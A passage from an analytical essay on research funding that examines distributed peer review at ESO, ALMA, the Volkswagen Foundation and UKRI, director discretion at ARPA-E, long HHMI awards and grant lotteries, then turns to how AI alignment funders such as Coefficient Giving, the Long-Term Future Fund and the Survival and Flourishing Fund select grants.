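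Kerzendorf and colleagues measured agreement as the share of proposals in the top quarter of one ranking that were also in the top quarter of another. For two random rankings, that share would be 25%. To see how consistent ordinary panels are, they used Patat's earlier study of about 15,000 ESO proposals, which compared sets of three panel members, each half of a six-person panel.

| Rankings compared | Shared top-quarter proposals |
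|---|---|
| Two sets of three applicants | 41% |
| Two sets of three panel members, before the meeting | 45% |
| Applicants and the panel, before its meeting | 37% |
| Applicants and the panel, after its meeting | 26% |

Applicants agreed with one another almost as often as panel members did, so the researchers concluded that the two processes are equally subjective. But in simulations where applicants and panel members judged alike, their rankings shared about 51% of the top quarter, because seven reviewers per proposal give a steadier average than three. The actual rankings shared 37%, though a single trial of this size could easily miss the true figure by 11 percentage points.

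After the panel met, its ranking agreed very little with the applicants' ranking. Of the 136 proposals that survived the early cut, only nine were in both the applicants' and the panel's top 34. Removing the weakest proposals makes agreement harder to find, as it did in the studies of NIH reviewers. The meeting also changed the panel's own ranking, and 15 of the 34 proposals in its top quarter dropped out of it. The panel may have corrected mistakes, or a few persuasive members may have swayed it. To find out which, ESO would have to follow up on the science that the proposals produced.

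Kerzendorf and colleagues describe distributed review as "statistically the same" as a traditional panel, which is fair for how much reviewers disagree but not for which proposals they choose.

ESO now uses distributed review for its smaller programmes. One of its reports on the method covers rounds up to Period 115, twelve half-yearly rounds after the experiment. The report is cited in *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026). According to that paper's title, older statistical methods of comparing texts still do better than generative AI at finding expert reviewers.

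### ALMA's change from panels to applicants

By 2019 ALMA needed 158 reviewers on 25 panels, three times as many as in its first round. It tried distributed review on 249 proposals in a supplementary call, and most of the applicants and reviewers supported using it for smaller proposals, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). In 2021 it used the method for 1,497 proposals in its main call. Since 2022 ALMA has used distributed review for everything except its Large Programs, which are about 2% of proposals.

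In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, John Carpenter and Andrea Corvillón, who work at the observatory, compare eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, using more than 20,000 proposals and 160,000 reviews. They can't separate the effects of distributed review from those of hiding applicants' names, because ALMA introduced both in the same round.

*Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Rankings* (2019) had already examined whether rankings varied with applicants' experience, region and gender, both before and after panel meetings. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (2022) notes that any such patterns arise mainly in the first stage, before reviewers talk to each other. Carpenter and Corvillón therefore compared distributed review mostly with the panels' first-stage rankings.

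Most of the patterns continued after the change. Applicants from Europe and North America still ranked above average, and men and women still did about equally well. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but this began in 2019, when ALMA stopped identifying the lead applicant but still used panels. Applicants from East Asia have ranked higher since 2022. The researchers suggest that reading other people's proposals may have taught applicants what a competitive one looks like, though this doesn't explain why applicants from Chile did not also improve. If people learn from their competitors' proposals, they might also copy the ones that win, but nobody has checked whether ALMA's proposals have become more alike.

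Reviewers disagree a great deal. In distributed review, about 26% of proposals received both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. Two reviewers put a pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Panel members agreed no more often before their meetings. After discussion they agreed 63–71% of the time, though in the NIH study agreement within a panel did not extend to other panels.

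Carpenter and Corvillón also checked whether the top 15% of proposals covered a wide range of science. ALMA has 58 keywords, and on average 87% of those in use appeared in the top group under either method. When a computer model sorted the proposals' text into 100 topics, 75% of the topics appeared in the top group under panels and 79% under distributed review.

These figures measure breadth, not novelty. A routine study of a rarely observed kind of star would add a keyword to the list, but a radical new method for studying ordinary galaxies would not. Breadth is also easy to achieve, because the top 15% contains about 240 proposals with one or two keywords each. Reviewers could cover most subjects even if they chose only the safest work on each.

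### Why agreement says little about novelty

Reviewers in these studies did not score novelty separately, although ESO's best grade was for "breakthrough science" and it asked reviewers whether the observations would add significantly to knowledge. The results therefore offer only indirect evidence on whether distributed review funds more novel research, by showing how closely applicants and panels agree.

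If the two methods chose nearly identical lists, they would fund nearly the same number of novel projects. But at the agreement levels ESO found, they could treat novelty very differently without anyone noticing. In a hypothetical round like ESO's, there are 172 proposals, and a fifth of them are novel but just as good as the rest. The panel scores the novel ones half a standard deviation too low, while the applicants score them fairly. In this example, the two methods would share 40% of their top quarter if neither were biased.

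Novel proposals would then make up about 11% of the panel's top quarter and 20% of the applicants' top quarter. But the overlap between the two lists would fall by less than one percentage point, while chance alone moves it by about 11 points. It would be just as hard to detect if applicants penalized novelty more than the panel did. Low agreement between applicants and a panel doesn't show that applicants are more adventurous, because two panels also disagree about most of their top choices.

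ALMA could test this directly, because it has the text of proposals from before and after 2021 and a model that sorts them by topic. It could score each proposal by how rarely earlier proposals combined the same topics, then compare how unusual proposals ranked in the two periods. The change to anonymous review would complicate the comparison, since hiding names may also help or hurt unusual proposals.

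## What distributed review has done to grant decisions

When the Volkswagen Foundation had its applicants and a panel judge the same 140 proposals, the applicants and the panel chose only three projects in common. Two groups of applicants would probably agree about as much. Distributed review took less than half as many weeks as the panel but more than six times as many hours of work. Most applicants expected it to select more adventurous projects, but the evaluators did not measure whether it did. Britain's main research funder now uses the method more widely, mainly because it is fast.

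### How the "Open Up" trial worked

"Open Up" supports interdisciplinary projects that explore new areas in the humanities and social sciences. In the 2024 round, the foundation put every proposal through both distributed review and panel review, and promised to fund the winners of each. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Applicants as reviewers*. Some of these researchers work for the foundation, but only those at universities analysed the interviews.

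In the distributed review, 323 applicants and co-applicants each scored four or five short, anonymous proposals. They gave an overall grade on a nine-step scale from C− to A+ and separate grades for four criteria. Software matched reviewers to proposals in their own discipline where it could. Each proposal received about ten reviews. The foundation dropped the highest and lowest overall scores, averaged the rest and selected the top ten proposals.

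For the panel review, staff first cut about half the proposals in each discipline, leaving 70. Two of the eight panel members read each one. The panel then met to discuss 42 proposals that had received at least one A grade, and recommended 11.

### Why only three winners matched

The two methods funded 18 projects between them. Three won under both methods, and the other 15 would have lost under the method that didn't pick them. If the panel and the applicants had picked at random, they would have had 0.8 projects in common on average, and three or more only about 3% of the time. They agreed more than chance would predict, but nearly all of that agreement came before the panel made its final choice.

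| Stage of panel review | Proposals left | Applicants' ten picks still in | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff shortlist | 70 | 9 | 5 |
| Panel discussion | 42 | 8 | 3 |
| Recommended for funding | 11 | 3 | 0.8 |

Eight of the applicants' ten picks were among the 42 proposals the panel discussed. The panel funded three of those eight, and drawing its 11 winners from the 42 at random would have funded about two. The Volkswagen Foundation's summary of the results, *Distributed Peer Review (DPR)*, describes the eight out of ten as a "high level of agreement". That is a fair description of how well applicants and the panel agreed on the top third of proposals, but not of how well they agreed on which ones to fund.

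Butters and colleagues also estimated how stable the applicants' own choices were. They resampled the reviews 500 times and recalculated the ranking each time. On average, 5.5 of the original ten winners won again. About three quarters of the proposals won at least once, and none won every time.

Even 5.5 is too high, because each simulated rerun reuses the reviews that chose the original winners. Differences between proposals explained only 8.9% of the variation in scores, so a single review has a reliability of 0.089. The formula for averaging reviews gives a reliability of 0.49 for ten reviews and 0.75 for 31. If scores follow a bell curve, two separate groups of applicants, each giving every proposal ten reviews, would agree on about three of their top ten proposals.

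The panel therefore agreed with the applicants about as much as a second group of applicants probably would have. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) suggests that funders should expect different outcomes because distributed review moves decisions from gatekeepers to an expert crowd. The crowd may well have different tastes, but a small overlap between its choices and the panel's isn't evidence of that, because noise alone would produce it.

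Individual scores gave a similar result. Butters and colleagues ranked the shortlisted proposals by one applicant's score and by one panel member's score, and 39% of the proposals in the top quarter of one ranking were also in the top quarter of the other, compared with 25% expected by chance. For two applicants, the overlap was 34%, according to slides by Stafford (2025), one of the evaluators. Applicants seem to have agreed with panel members at least as well as with one another.

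Some of the disagreement came from reviewers being generally strict or generous, which explained 20% of the variation in scores. When the evaluators removed each proposal's highest and lowest scores, that share fell to 9.2%, and the share explained by the proposals rose to 19.1%. But removing the extremes narrows the spread of scores however much reviewers disagree, so the untrimmed figures better measure their agreement.

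In the newsletter post *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford suspects that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact or the risk of failure. He notes that some people see this instability as a reason to hold a partial lottery, but he thinks it is just as legitimate to try to improve review, perhaps by asking reviewers only to identify projects that can't work. That would resemble the screen in a lottery scheme, where reviewers could also mistake an unfamiliar project for an unworkable one.

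### Faster decisions, more hours

Distributed review took about six weeks, while the panel's steps took 13 to 14. The median applicant spent four hours reviewing and the median panel member almost ten, not counting the panel meeting. *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), bases its reported 60% saving in individual reviewing time on these medians.

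In total, however, applicants spent 1,763 hours, compared with 279 for the panel and staff, including shortlisting and the meeting. Distributed review moves work from a few panel members to hundreds of applicants, most of whom won't win a grant. In return, each proposal gets a median of about 12 hours of reading, compared with 45 minutes to four hours in the panel process. Applicants also receive about ten sets of comments, while the panel sends none.

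After the decisions, 83% of funded and 60% of unfunded respondents felt positive about taking part in such a call again, though only 127 people answered and winners were more likely to reply. Before the trial, 77% of applicants had expected the method to find suitable reviewers, but afterwards only 51% rated their reviewers' expertise as good. Applicants had no panel comments to compare these reviews with, and even co-applicants often disagreed about whether a review of their joint proposal was constructive. Panel members rated their own fit with the proposals at 5.02 out of seven on average, barely above the applicants' 4.92.

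Applications rose by 18% between the first and second rounds with distributed review, although staff had feared that the extra work would put people off. Having two chances to win may have attracted some applicants. In the 2024 round, funding both lists raised the success rate from 8% to 13%.

### Did applicants choose more adventurous projects?

In RoRI's *Researchers optimistic about Distributed Peer Review* (2024), 70% of applicants expected distributed review to select more adventurous proposals than the panel would. Fewer than half expected the two methods to choose similar proposals, and the choices did differ. The evaluators did not compare how novel the two sets of winners were, so they never tested whether distributed review selected more adventurous proposals.

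Of the four criteria, "exploratory nature and novelty" and "originality" came closest to measuring novelty. Applicants gave average scores of 6.03 and 5.67 out of nine on these, and panel members gave 6.18 and 5.90. The panel's higher averages don't show that it saw more novelty in the same work, because it scored only the 70 proposals that staff had shortlisted.

In both groups, originality scores were the most strongly linked to overall scores. But the same person gave both scores, so the link doesn't show that either group rewards projects that depart from existing work.

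The interviews were mixed on whether distributed review favours original research. Some suggested that panel members paid more attention to feasibility and methods, while applicants cared more about the originality of the central idea. Stafford's slides list a view that distributed review favours innovative work over "ivory tower discussions". But one member of the foundation's staff said that, to help risky projects, they would "maybe advocate and go for the panel meeting". A staff member can remind a panel what the call is for, which is harder to do with 323 people reviewing at home.

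One result gives a reason to doubt that applicants are especially generous to novel work when they review it. Reviewers reported the lowest and highest scores they had considered, and the evaluators took the gap as a measure of their uncertainty. Each extra point of uncertainty was associated with a score 0.22 points lower, so if novel proposals make reviewers less certain, they would score slightly lower on average. Butters and colleagues say the effect on final ranks was limited, but their estimate is imprecise, and an extra point of average uncertainty could have moved a proposal anywhere from up two places to down 34.

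The projects the applicants chose were also about as varied in subject as the panel's, listing 22 disciplines to the panel's 21, though neither count measures how novel the projects were.

The foundation could still test the claim using the 70 shortlisted proposals, since the applicants and the panel both scored all of them. Someone could code each proposal for new combinations of ideas, as the librarian did at the medical school, and check whether applicants' scores fall less steeply with novelty than panel members' scores do. Comparing the seven projects that only the applicants chose with the eight that only the panel chose wouldn't be enough, because with so few projects it would reliably detect only a novelty gap of at least about 45 percentile points.

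### Are more distant reviewers kinder to novelty?

One argument for distributed review is that novel proposals should do better under it, because applicants are further from each topic than invited specialists and distant reviewers are more generous. Butters and colleagues suggest more cautiously that a mixed pool of reviewers could help funding calls that seek innovation, because experts in a field may put feasibility before novelty.

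Applicants may not be more distant from the proposals than panel members are. In "Open Up", about two thirds of the reviews came from people in the proposal's own discipline, and applicants rated their fit with the proposals about as highly as panel members did.

Distant reviewers seem slightly more generous. The published analysis of the trial found that reviewers from other disciplines gave slightly higher scores, although Stafford wrote in his newsletter that distance made no difference. Judging by the test statistic, their scores were about a quarter of a point higher on the nine-point scale. In the medical school experiment, the most distant reviewers scored 0.86 points out of ten higher than the closest.

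But scoring every proposal higher doesn't help novel ones in particular. If an outsider adds half a point to both the biologist's strange idea and her rival's safe one, their order stays the same. To favor novel proposals, outsiders would have to penalize novelty less than specialists do. The medical school experiment did not detect any change in the novelty penalty as reviewers' expertise got further from the proposal's topic, though its estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

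Novel proposals could still gain if they drew more outside reviewers than other proposals, which is plausible for projects that cross fields. Suppose six of the biologist's ten reviewers come from other disciplines instead of the usual three or four. If outsiders score her a quarter of a point higher, her average would rise by about 0.06 points. The standard deviation of proposals' averages in "Open Up" was about 0.8 points, so she would hardly move in the ranking. Even with the larger gap from the medical school, she would gain only about 0.2 points out of ten, less than a tenth of the estimated penalty for the most novel proposals.

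### Britain's fellowship trial

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the government jointly run the UK Metascience Unit, which tests ways of funding research. The unit first tried distributed review on fellowships for early-career researchers who study how AI is changing science. UKRI (2025) said in the call's rules that the field was new and lacked "a deep pool of established figures" to act as reviewers, so applicants might be the best judges. The programme gave £4 million to 29 researchers, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI’s impact on science*.

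The fellowship trial cut the time from the application deadline to the funding decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. This doesn't show whether distributed review changed which projects won. Butters and colleagues describe "Open Up" as the first trial to run both distributed and panel review on the same proposals (though ESO had done so for telescope time), so the fellowship trial had no panel ranking to compare with.

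### The Pioneer Awards: applicants screen and a panel decides

UKRI's biology council, BBSRC, then used distributed review in a scheme that asks for novel work. According to UKRI's *BBSRC Pioneer Awards 2025 to 26*, projects must be early-stage, lack preliminary data and explore "visionary and untested ideas". The council expected to fund 18 to 20 grants from a £5 million budget, and it accepted that some projects would disprove their central idea.

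In one version of the scheme's equality assessment, UKRI (2025) said that applicants "may be the best placed to judge other applications" because of the high appetite for risk and the lack of preliminary data. In another version (UKRI, 2025), it said only that applicants could "play a useful role" in prioritising ideas. The weaker wording fits what BBSRC asked applicants to do.

Under the rules in UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* (2025), each project lead scored six to eight applications from 1 to 6 after reading only the summary and the section on the project's vision. At least one panel member also assessed each application. This stage was meant to reduce the field to between 90 and 120 applications. Expert panels that included no applicants then read those in full and chose the winners without seeing the scores applicants had given. To prevent strategic scoring, BBSRC split the applications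 into two pools and had applicants review only the pool they weren't competing in.

Applicants therefore decided which proposals reached the panels, and the panels decided which of those to fund. Suppose the applicants treat novelty fairly and send the panel 100 proposals, 20 of them novel and just as good as the rest. If the panel scores the novel ones half a standard deviation too low and funds 19 proposals, about two of the winners will be novel instead of about four. A fair screen helps novel proposals reach the panel, but it doesn't stop the panel from marking them down.

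Two other rules could help or hurt novel proposals. Applicants reviewing each other's proposals read only the vision section, which kept them from dwelling on methods and feasibility, where unusual projects tend to look weak. When scores for a proposal diverged widely, moderators could advise BBSRC to exclude some of the reviews. If they excluded a very high score because the others were low, the proposal would lose its strongest supporter, but excluding an unjustified low score would help it.

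If the scheme funded unusually novel work, its brief, the short reading and the choice of reviewers could each help explain why. UKRI could separate some of these effects with data it already has. A panel member assessed every application at the first stage, including those that went no further, so UKRI could compare how applicants and panel members scored the more novel ones. It surveyed panel members in June 2026 and applicants in July and August, and the Metascience Unit is due to evaluate the process.

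### Why the method is spreading

From October 2026, UKRI plans to use distributed review more often for calls that attract many applications. Its announcement, *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*, cites "promising trials" by its social science and biology councils. It gives speed and workload as the reasons, with a target of cutting grant processing times by at least half by 2031. It does not give novelty as a reason, although reviewers in one distributed review call, for sustainable AI technologies, assess "risk and reward" as a separate criterion, according to UKRI's *Distributed Peer Review* rules for that call.

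According to the same rules, the Dutch Research Council is trying distributed review in one of its open competitions in the sciences. Butters and colleagues summarize earlier trials by funders, with results from the American and British ones but none from the Dutch one. Stafford mentions a different Dutch study, in which two ordinary panels judged the same proposals and agreed only a little better than chance.

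Applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants has halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Those changes would cut a success rate of 25% to about 7%.

As in the imaginary call, a novelty penalty does more damage when the funding line is that strict. Distributed review can provide enough reviewers for all those applications, but it will reduce the damage only if applicants penalise novelty less than panels do.

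## Whether discretion, grant terms and applicants matter more than the selection rule

Lotteries and distributed review change how a funder sorts the proposals it has received. According to the last two of the four views, the problem is that averaging scores hides one reviewer's enthusiasm, or that grant terms make researchers cautious before they apply. Programme directors at an American energy agency overruled their reviewers on about half the projects they funded, but the evidence that their choices were more novel is weak. There is stronger evidence that long, forgiving awards to biomedical scientists produced novel work, although the funder hand-picked the recipients. In Britain a lottery seems to have changed who applies, but nobody has measured whether lotteries change what applicants propose.

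### Directors who can overrule the reviewers

ARPA-E is the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology. It copies DARPA, the military research agency, which lets its staff choose projects. ARPA-E hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. Each director designs a programme around a target, such as a cheaper battery for electric cars, and invites proposals. Usually two to four outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and applicants can reply to their comments. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the agency considers what each project could achieve if it succeeded, and doesn't always follow the reviewers' ranking.

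ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but lets its directors ignore them, so outsiders can see how far the directors depart from the scores. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) measured this for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. If a programme funded nine projects, the paper counted any of them that was not among the nine best average scores as "promoted". Of 165 completed projects, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been closer to 69% if the directors had ignored the scores, so they paid some attention to the reviewers but often overruled them. By comparison, the Swiss tie-breaking method would have changed about two grants in 32.

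The directors also seem to have favoured proposals with one strong supporter. The table shows how a proposal's chance of funding changed with its scores, compared with other proposals in the same programme.

| One point more on | Change in the chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Average score | +19 percentage points |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation), for the same average | +14 |
| Highest score, for the same lowest score | +16 |
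| Lowest score, for the same highest score | +3 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The biologist with one 5 and two 2s has the same average score, 3, as a rival with three 3s, but by the last two estimates a director would be about 30 percentage points more likely to fund her. The result for spread lost statistical significance when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, while the preference for a high top score held up. The directors may not have been reacting to the scores at all, since they also read the proposals and the applicants' replies.

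### Whether the directors chose more novel projects

A director who backs proposals that reviewers disagree about may not be backing novel ones, because reviewers in the medical school experiment didn't disagree more about the most novel proposals than about the others.

Goldstein and Kearney looked for more direct evidence by counting 15 words, such as "risky" and "ambitious", in the reviewers' written comments. If every reviewer called a proposal "creative", its chance of funding was 38 points higher than that of a proposal with the same average score and no such comment. But only 2% of reviews used the word, and with 15 words tested, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least one would show such a strong result by luck. "Novel" appeared in 21% of reviews but wasn't associated with better scores or a better chance of funding. "New" and "original" weren't associated with a better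 chance of funding either. Reviewers may write "novel" as routine praise, so this isn't strong evidence that the directors didn't favour new ideas, but the claim that they did depends on one rarely used word.

The promoted projects did about as well as the rest in the short term. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper and 3.1 points more likely to attract investors, form a company or otherwise reach the market. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, and the true difference for papers could plausibly be anywhere from 20 points lower to about 10 points higher. Projects that would have lost under a ranking by lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application. That could mean a lone critic is sometimes right, though in 15 tests of this kind chance alone would produce at least one such result about half the time.

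These results don't show that the directors chose better than a ranking would have. The high-scoring proposals they turned down never became ARPA-E projects, so their outcomes can't be compared with those of the funded projects. Directors presumably saw something good in the low-scoring proposals they picked, so low scores could still be a useful guide to how the rejected ones would have done. The study also ended only six years after the oldest projects began, too early to see the rare large successes the agency is looking for.

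Directors can also choose projects that complement one another, which neither a draw nor a set of independent reviewers can do. ARPA-E's battery programme funded work on new anode materials, on manufacturing methods and on batteries without lithium, so that one failure would not end the whole effort. An outside reviewer who reads six proposals can't see which approaches are missing. Some directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they mixed safe projects with risky ones, while others preferred high risk throughout, so the result depends a good deal on the director.

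A golden ticket gives each reviewer a little of the same power. But jurors in the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme seldom used their similar wildcards, so the power to overrule colleagues may not be enough by itself. ARPA-E's directors can't make a career at the agency, so they have little reason to build a safe record, and staff described a culture that pushed them to take risks. A juror who uses a wildcard, by contrast, has to defend an odd choice in front of colleagues and probably gains little if it turns out well.

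### Long awards that tolerate failure

The best-known evidence on grant terms comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research. It appoints scientists for five years, lets them change direction, and tolerates early failure. If it does not renew an appointment, it phases out the money over a couple of years. A standard NIH grant typically lasts three to five years and pays for a project defined in advance, and a scientist with little to show at the end will struggle to renew it.

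In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed in the mid-1990s with several hundred NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They estimated from each scientist's record how likely the institute would have been to appoint them, and gave more weight to the prizewinners who looked most like appointees. They then compared how each group's output changed over time. For example, if an appointee went from four papers a year to six while similar prizewinners went from four to five, they would attribute one extra paper a year to the appointment.

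Judging by the comparison, the appointees published 39% more papers than they would have without the award, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment.

Flops rose about as much as total output, so an appointee's paper was no more likely than before to be a flop, although the increase is often taken as a sign of greater risk-taking. A paper was about 40% more likely to reach the top 1% (1.96 divided by 1.39). The awards therefore seem to have added unusually successful papers without making failure more common, at least among published papers.

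Unlike most of the lottery evaluations, this study also measured the direction of the research. Appointees' papers used newer MeSH keywords than those of the comparison group, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. A wider range of journals cited the work. The keyword measures share the weakness of other keyword counts, since a scientist can adopt a fashionable new term without having a new idea. But they suggest that the scientists moved into areas that were new to them.

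The main objection is that the institute chose different people. Weighting can only account for what appears in the records, such as papers, citations, age and field. The institute's advisers could also judge unpublished results and how a scientist talked about future plans. If they were good at spotting people about to make a breakthrough, those people would have outperformed the prizewinners even on ordinary grants. The awards brought more money and prestige as well as more time, so the 96% can't be credited to tolerance of failure alone. The study also concerns a small elite, and a researcher with an average record might use five free years quite differently.

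A funder could remove the first objection by choosing winners in the usual way and then drawing lots to decide which get seven-year grants and which get three-year grants. The two groups would differ only by chance, so if both had the same annual budget, any later difference in novelty would come from the length of the grant and not from who was selected or how much they could spend each year.

### How competition can use up the value of a grant

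Gross and Bergstrom model grant competitions as contests to study how they affect applicants' use of time. In the model, each researcher has an idea and knows roughly what it is worth. Time spent improving a proposal is time not spent on research. The funder supports the strongest proposals, so each applicant keeps improving theirs as long as the better chance of winning justifies the extra time.

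In a simplified version, 100 researchers have ideas worth between 1 and 100 units, where one unit is the science a researcher could do in a day. The funder has 20 grants.

1. If a winning proposal took 50 days to write, everyone with an idea worth more than 50 would write one. That makes 50 strong proposals for 20 grants.
2. Some of those applicants would spend longer to get ahead, and the others would have to match them or drop out.
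3. The race stops when a winning proposal takes 80 days, because only the 20 people with ideas worth more than 80 still find it worthwhile.
4. Those 20 ideas are worth about 90 each, or 1,800 in total. Writing the proposals cost 1,600, so the competition adds only about 200 units of science.

If the funder instead screens the proposals, passes 50 and draws 20 winners from them at random, each applicant who passes has a 40% chance. An idea worth 50 then justifies only 20 days of writing, so applicants stop there. Writing all 50 proposals takes 1,000 days. The winning ideas are worth 75 each on average, or 1,500 in total, so the net gain is 500. The lottery funds weaker ideas but still leaves science better off, because applicants waste less time.

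Applicants spend even more effort on proposals if they want grants for reasons other than the science, such as promotion. Suppose winning is worth an extra 30 units to the applicant. Competition then pushes the time spent on a winning proposal up to 110 days, and the 20 winners spend 2,200 units writing up ideas worth 1,800. Gross and Bergstrom reach the same conclusion with their fuller model, in which a competition with few awards can hold science back.

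The model does not cover novelty, and a researcher could use the days saved to do more of the same work. But surveys can test its prediction that applicants who face a lottery will spend less time on their proposals.

### What applicants in New Zealand said they did

Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, emailed 325 people who had applied for New Zealand's Explorer Grants between 2013 and 2019, and 126 replied. Of these, 69% said that knowing about the draw made no difference to how they approached or wrote the application, and 25% said that it did. Asked about the time they spent, 75% reported no difference, 16% spent less and 5% spent more. Similarly, only about one applicant in six in the Austrian surveys said the draw had changed how they prepared.

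New Zealand's draw decided much less than its reputation suggests, so this result only appears to contradict the model. Of 394 applications over the seven years, 308 failed the screen. The draw funded 56 of the remaining 86, and in 2016 and 2018 every proposal that reached it won. An applicant's chances depended mostly on persuading three reviewers, as they would under an ordinary panel. In the model, applicants put in less effort when proposals have to meet a lower standard, and a screen that rejects 78% of applications keeps that standard high. Liu and colleagues give much the same explanation, and suggest that a lottery may save applicants time only where there is little or no peer review. They also point out that applicants who lose the draw may be able to resubmit the same proposal without spending time revising it.

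The survey has limits. Applicants were recalling work from up to five years earlier, and among those who applied before 2019, 61% of winners replied, compared with 24% of those who failed the screen. Liu and colleagues also didn't ask whether the draw had led applicants to choose a bolder project, so a yes to the question about approach could mean that or only that someone had written the proposal differently. One person who changed their approach had concentrated on showing that the project was transformative and knew that nobody would rank it. Their answer mixes the effect of the draw with the effect of requiring transformative projects.

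The survey also went only to applicants, so it missed anyone who stayed away because of the lottery or had never heard of the scheme.

### More applicants at the British Academy

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, began a lottery for its £10,000 small research grants in 2022. About 60% of applications pass screening and enter the draw.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, tested whether partial randomisation affected who applied for the Academy's small grants. They compared applications before and after the switch with those for the Academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships, which they used to estimate what would have happened anyway (a method called difference-in-differences). They estimated that the switch brought in about 500 more applicants a year.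 Numbers rose in every demographic group they analysed, most steeply among Asian and British Asian researchers, so white applicants made up a smaller share.

The method assumes that, without the draw, demand for small grants and fellowships would have moved together. That may not hold, because the fellowships are meant for particular career stages. For example, if universities cut their own research budgets after 2022, more people would want £10,000 from the Academy whether or not it held a draw. Still, this is better evidence than any survey of people who had already applied, because it also counts those who would not have applied without the draw.

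A lottery may attract applicants who think it improves their odds. Davies and Ingram cite the 2023 review for UK Research and Innovation, which reported that applications had risen at three funders for that reason. In their own small lottery at Leeds, seven of the 12 applicants who answered said the draw had not affected their decision to apply, and three said it had discouraged them. In Switzerland the number of applications did not rise, perhaps because so few proposals reached the draw.

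More applicants can also cancel out the time a lottery saves. According to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025), a round used to attract about 600 applications, and the latest attracted more than 1,100. If each takes ten days to write, the median in New Zealand, the total rises from 6,000 days to 11,000. For the lottery to save time overall, applicants would have to cut their writing time by about 45%, far more than the New Zealand answers suggest anyone did.

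### New applicants and new ideas

By a rough estimate, slightly more than half of the rise in the non-white share of British Academy grant winners came from who applied, and the rest from how the Academy chose. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that the non-white share of applications rose from 25% to 35%, and the share of winners from 19% to 34%. If non-white applicants had kept their old odds of winning relative to white applicants, the change in applications alone would have raised their share of winners to about 27%, which accounts for about 8 points of the 15-point rise.

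The same calculation for novelty would need a count of novel proposals before and after the switch, which the Academy has not published. Thomas and colleagues mention the potential for a wider "diversity of ideas", but they counted people rather than ideas.

To make the pool much more novel, the newcomers would have to propose novel work far more often than the original applicants. Suppose a fifth of the original 600 applications were novel, as in the imaginary call. For novel proposals to make up 30% of 1,100 applications, about 42% of the 500 extra ones would have to be novel, about twice the original rate. If the newcomers proposed novel work as often as the original applicants, the draw would fund the same number of novel projects as before.

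Researchers may adapt their proposals more to the call for applications than to the lottery, as the Austrian surveys suggest. To test this, the British Academy could check whether people who applied both before and after 2022 combined ideas in more unusual ways in their later proposals. Comparing each person with their own earlier proposals would prevent new applicants from distorting the result. The fellowship applications would show how much proposals were changing anyway.

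## What the results mean for funders of AI alignment research

Funders of AI alignment research choose grants through staff, invited experts or panels, and none appears to have tried a lottery or distributed review. Results from other fields apply only partly. A lottery needs more fundable proposals than grants, but staff at the largest alignment funder say they are short of grantmakers and good applications, not money. Most funding rounds are also too small to show whether a new selection rule funds more novel work, though a funder can avoid much of this problem by applying two rules to the same proposals.

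### How alignment funders choose now

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of funders on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million for 2025 and a staff of 70. According to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, its technical safety call that year had about $40 million to spend in five months across 21 research areas. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Staff then investigated the promising ones, with a short video call for small grants and longer discussions for large ones. The published steps don't include a review panel.

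The Long-Term Future Fund makes much smaller grants, many of them to individuals. In 2023, one fund manager scored each application from −5 to +5, others could add scores, and the fund paid for applications whose average score passed 2.9. Longterm Wiki's *Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF)*, which is machine-compiled and therefore a weak source, gives a 19.3% acceptance rate for that year and a median grant of $25,000.

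The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its S-Process, invited "recommenders" estimate how valuable each extra dollar would be to each applicant, and Tallinn similarly estimates the value of entrusting more money to each recommender. Software then simulates the allocation. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders in three tracks recommended $34.33 million in 2025. The money went to 89 organisations, with about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

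The fund planned to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round. Applicants need a small early award, a Speculation Grant, to be sure of consideration. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. This figure leaves out applicants who weren't evaluated because they failed to get the early award, so it isn't an acceptance rate.

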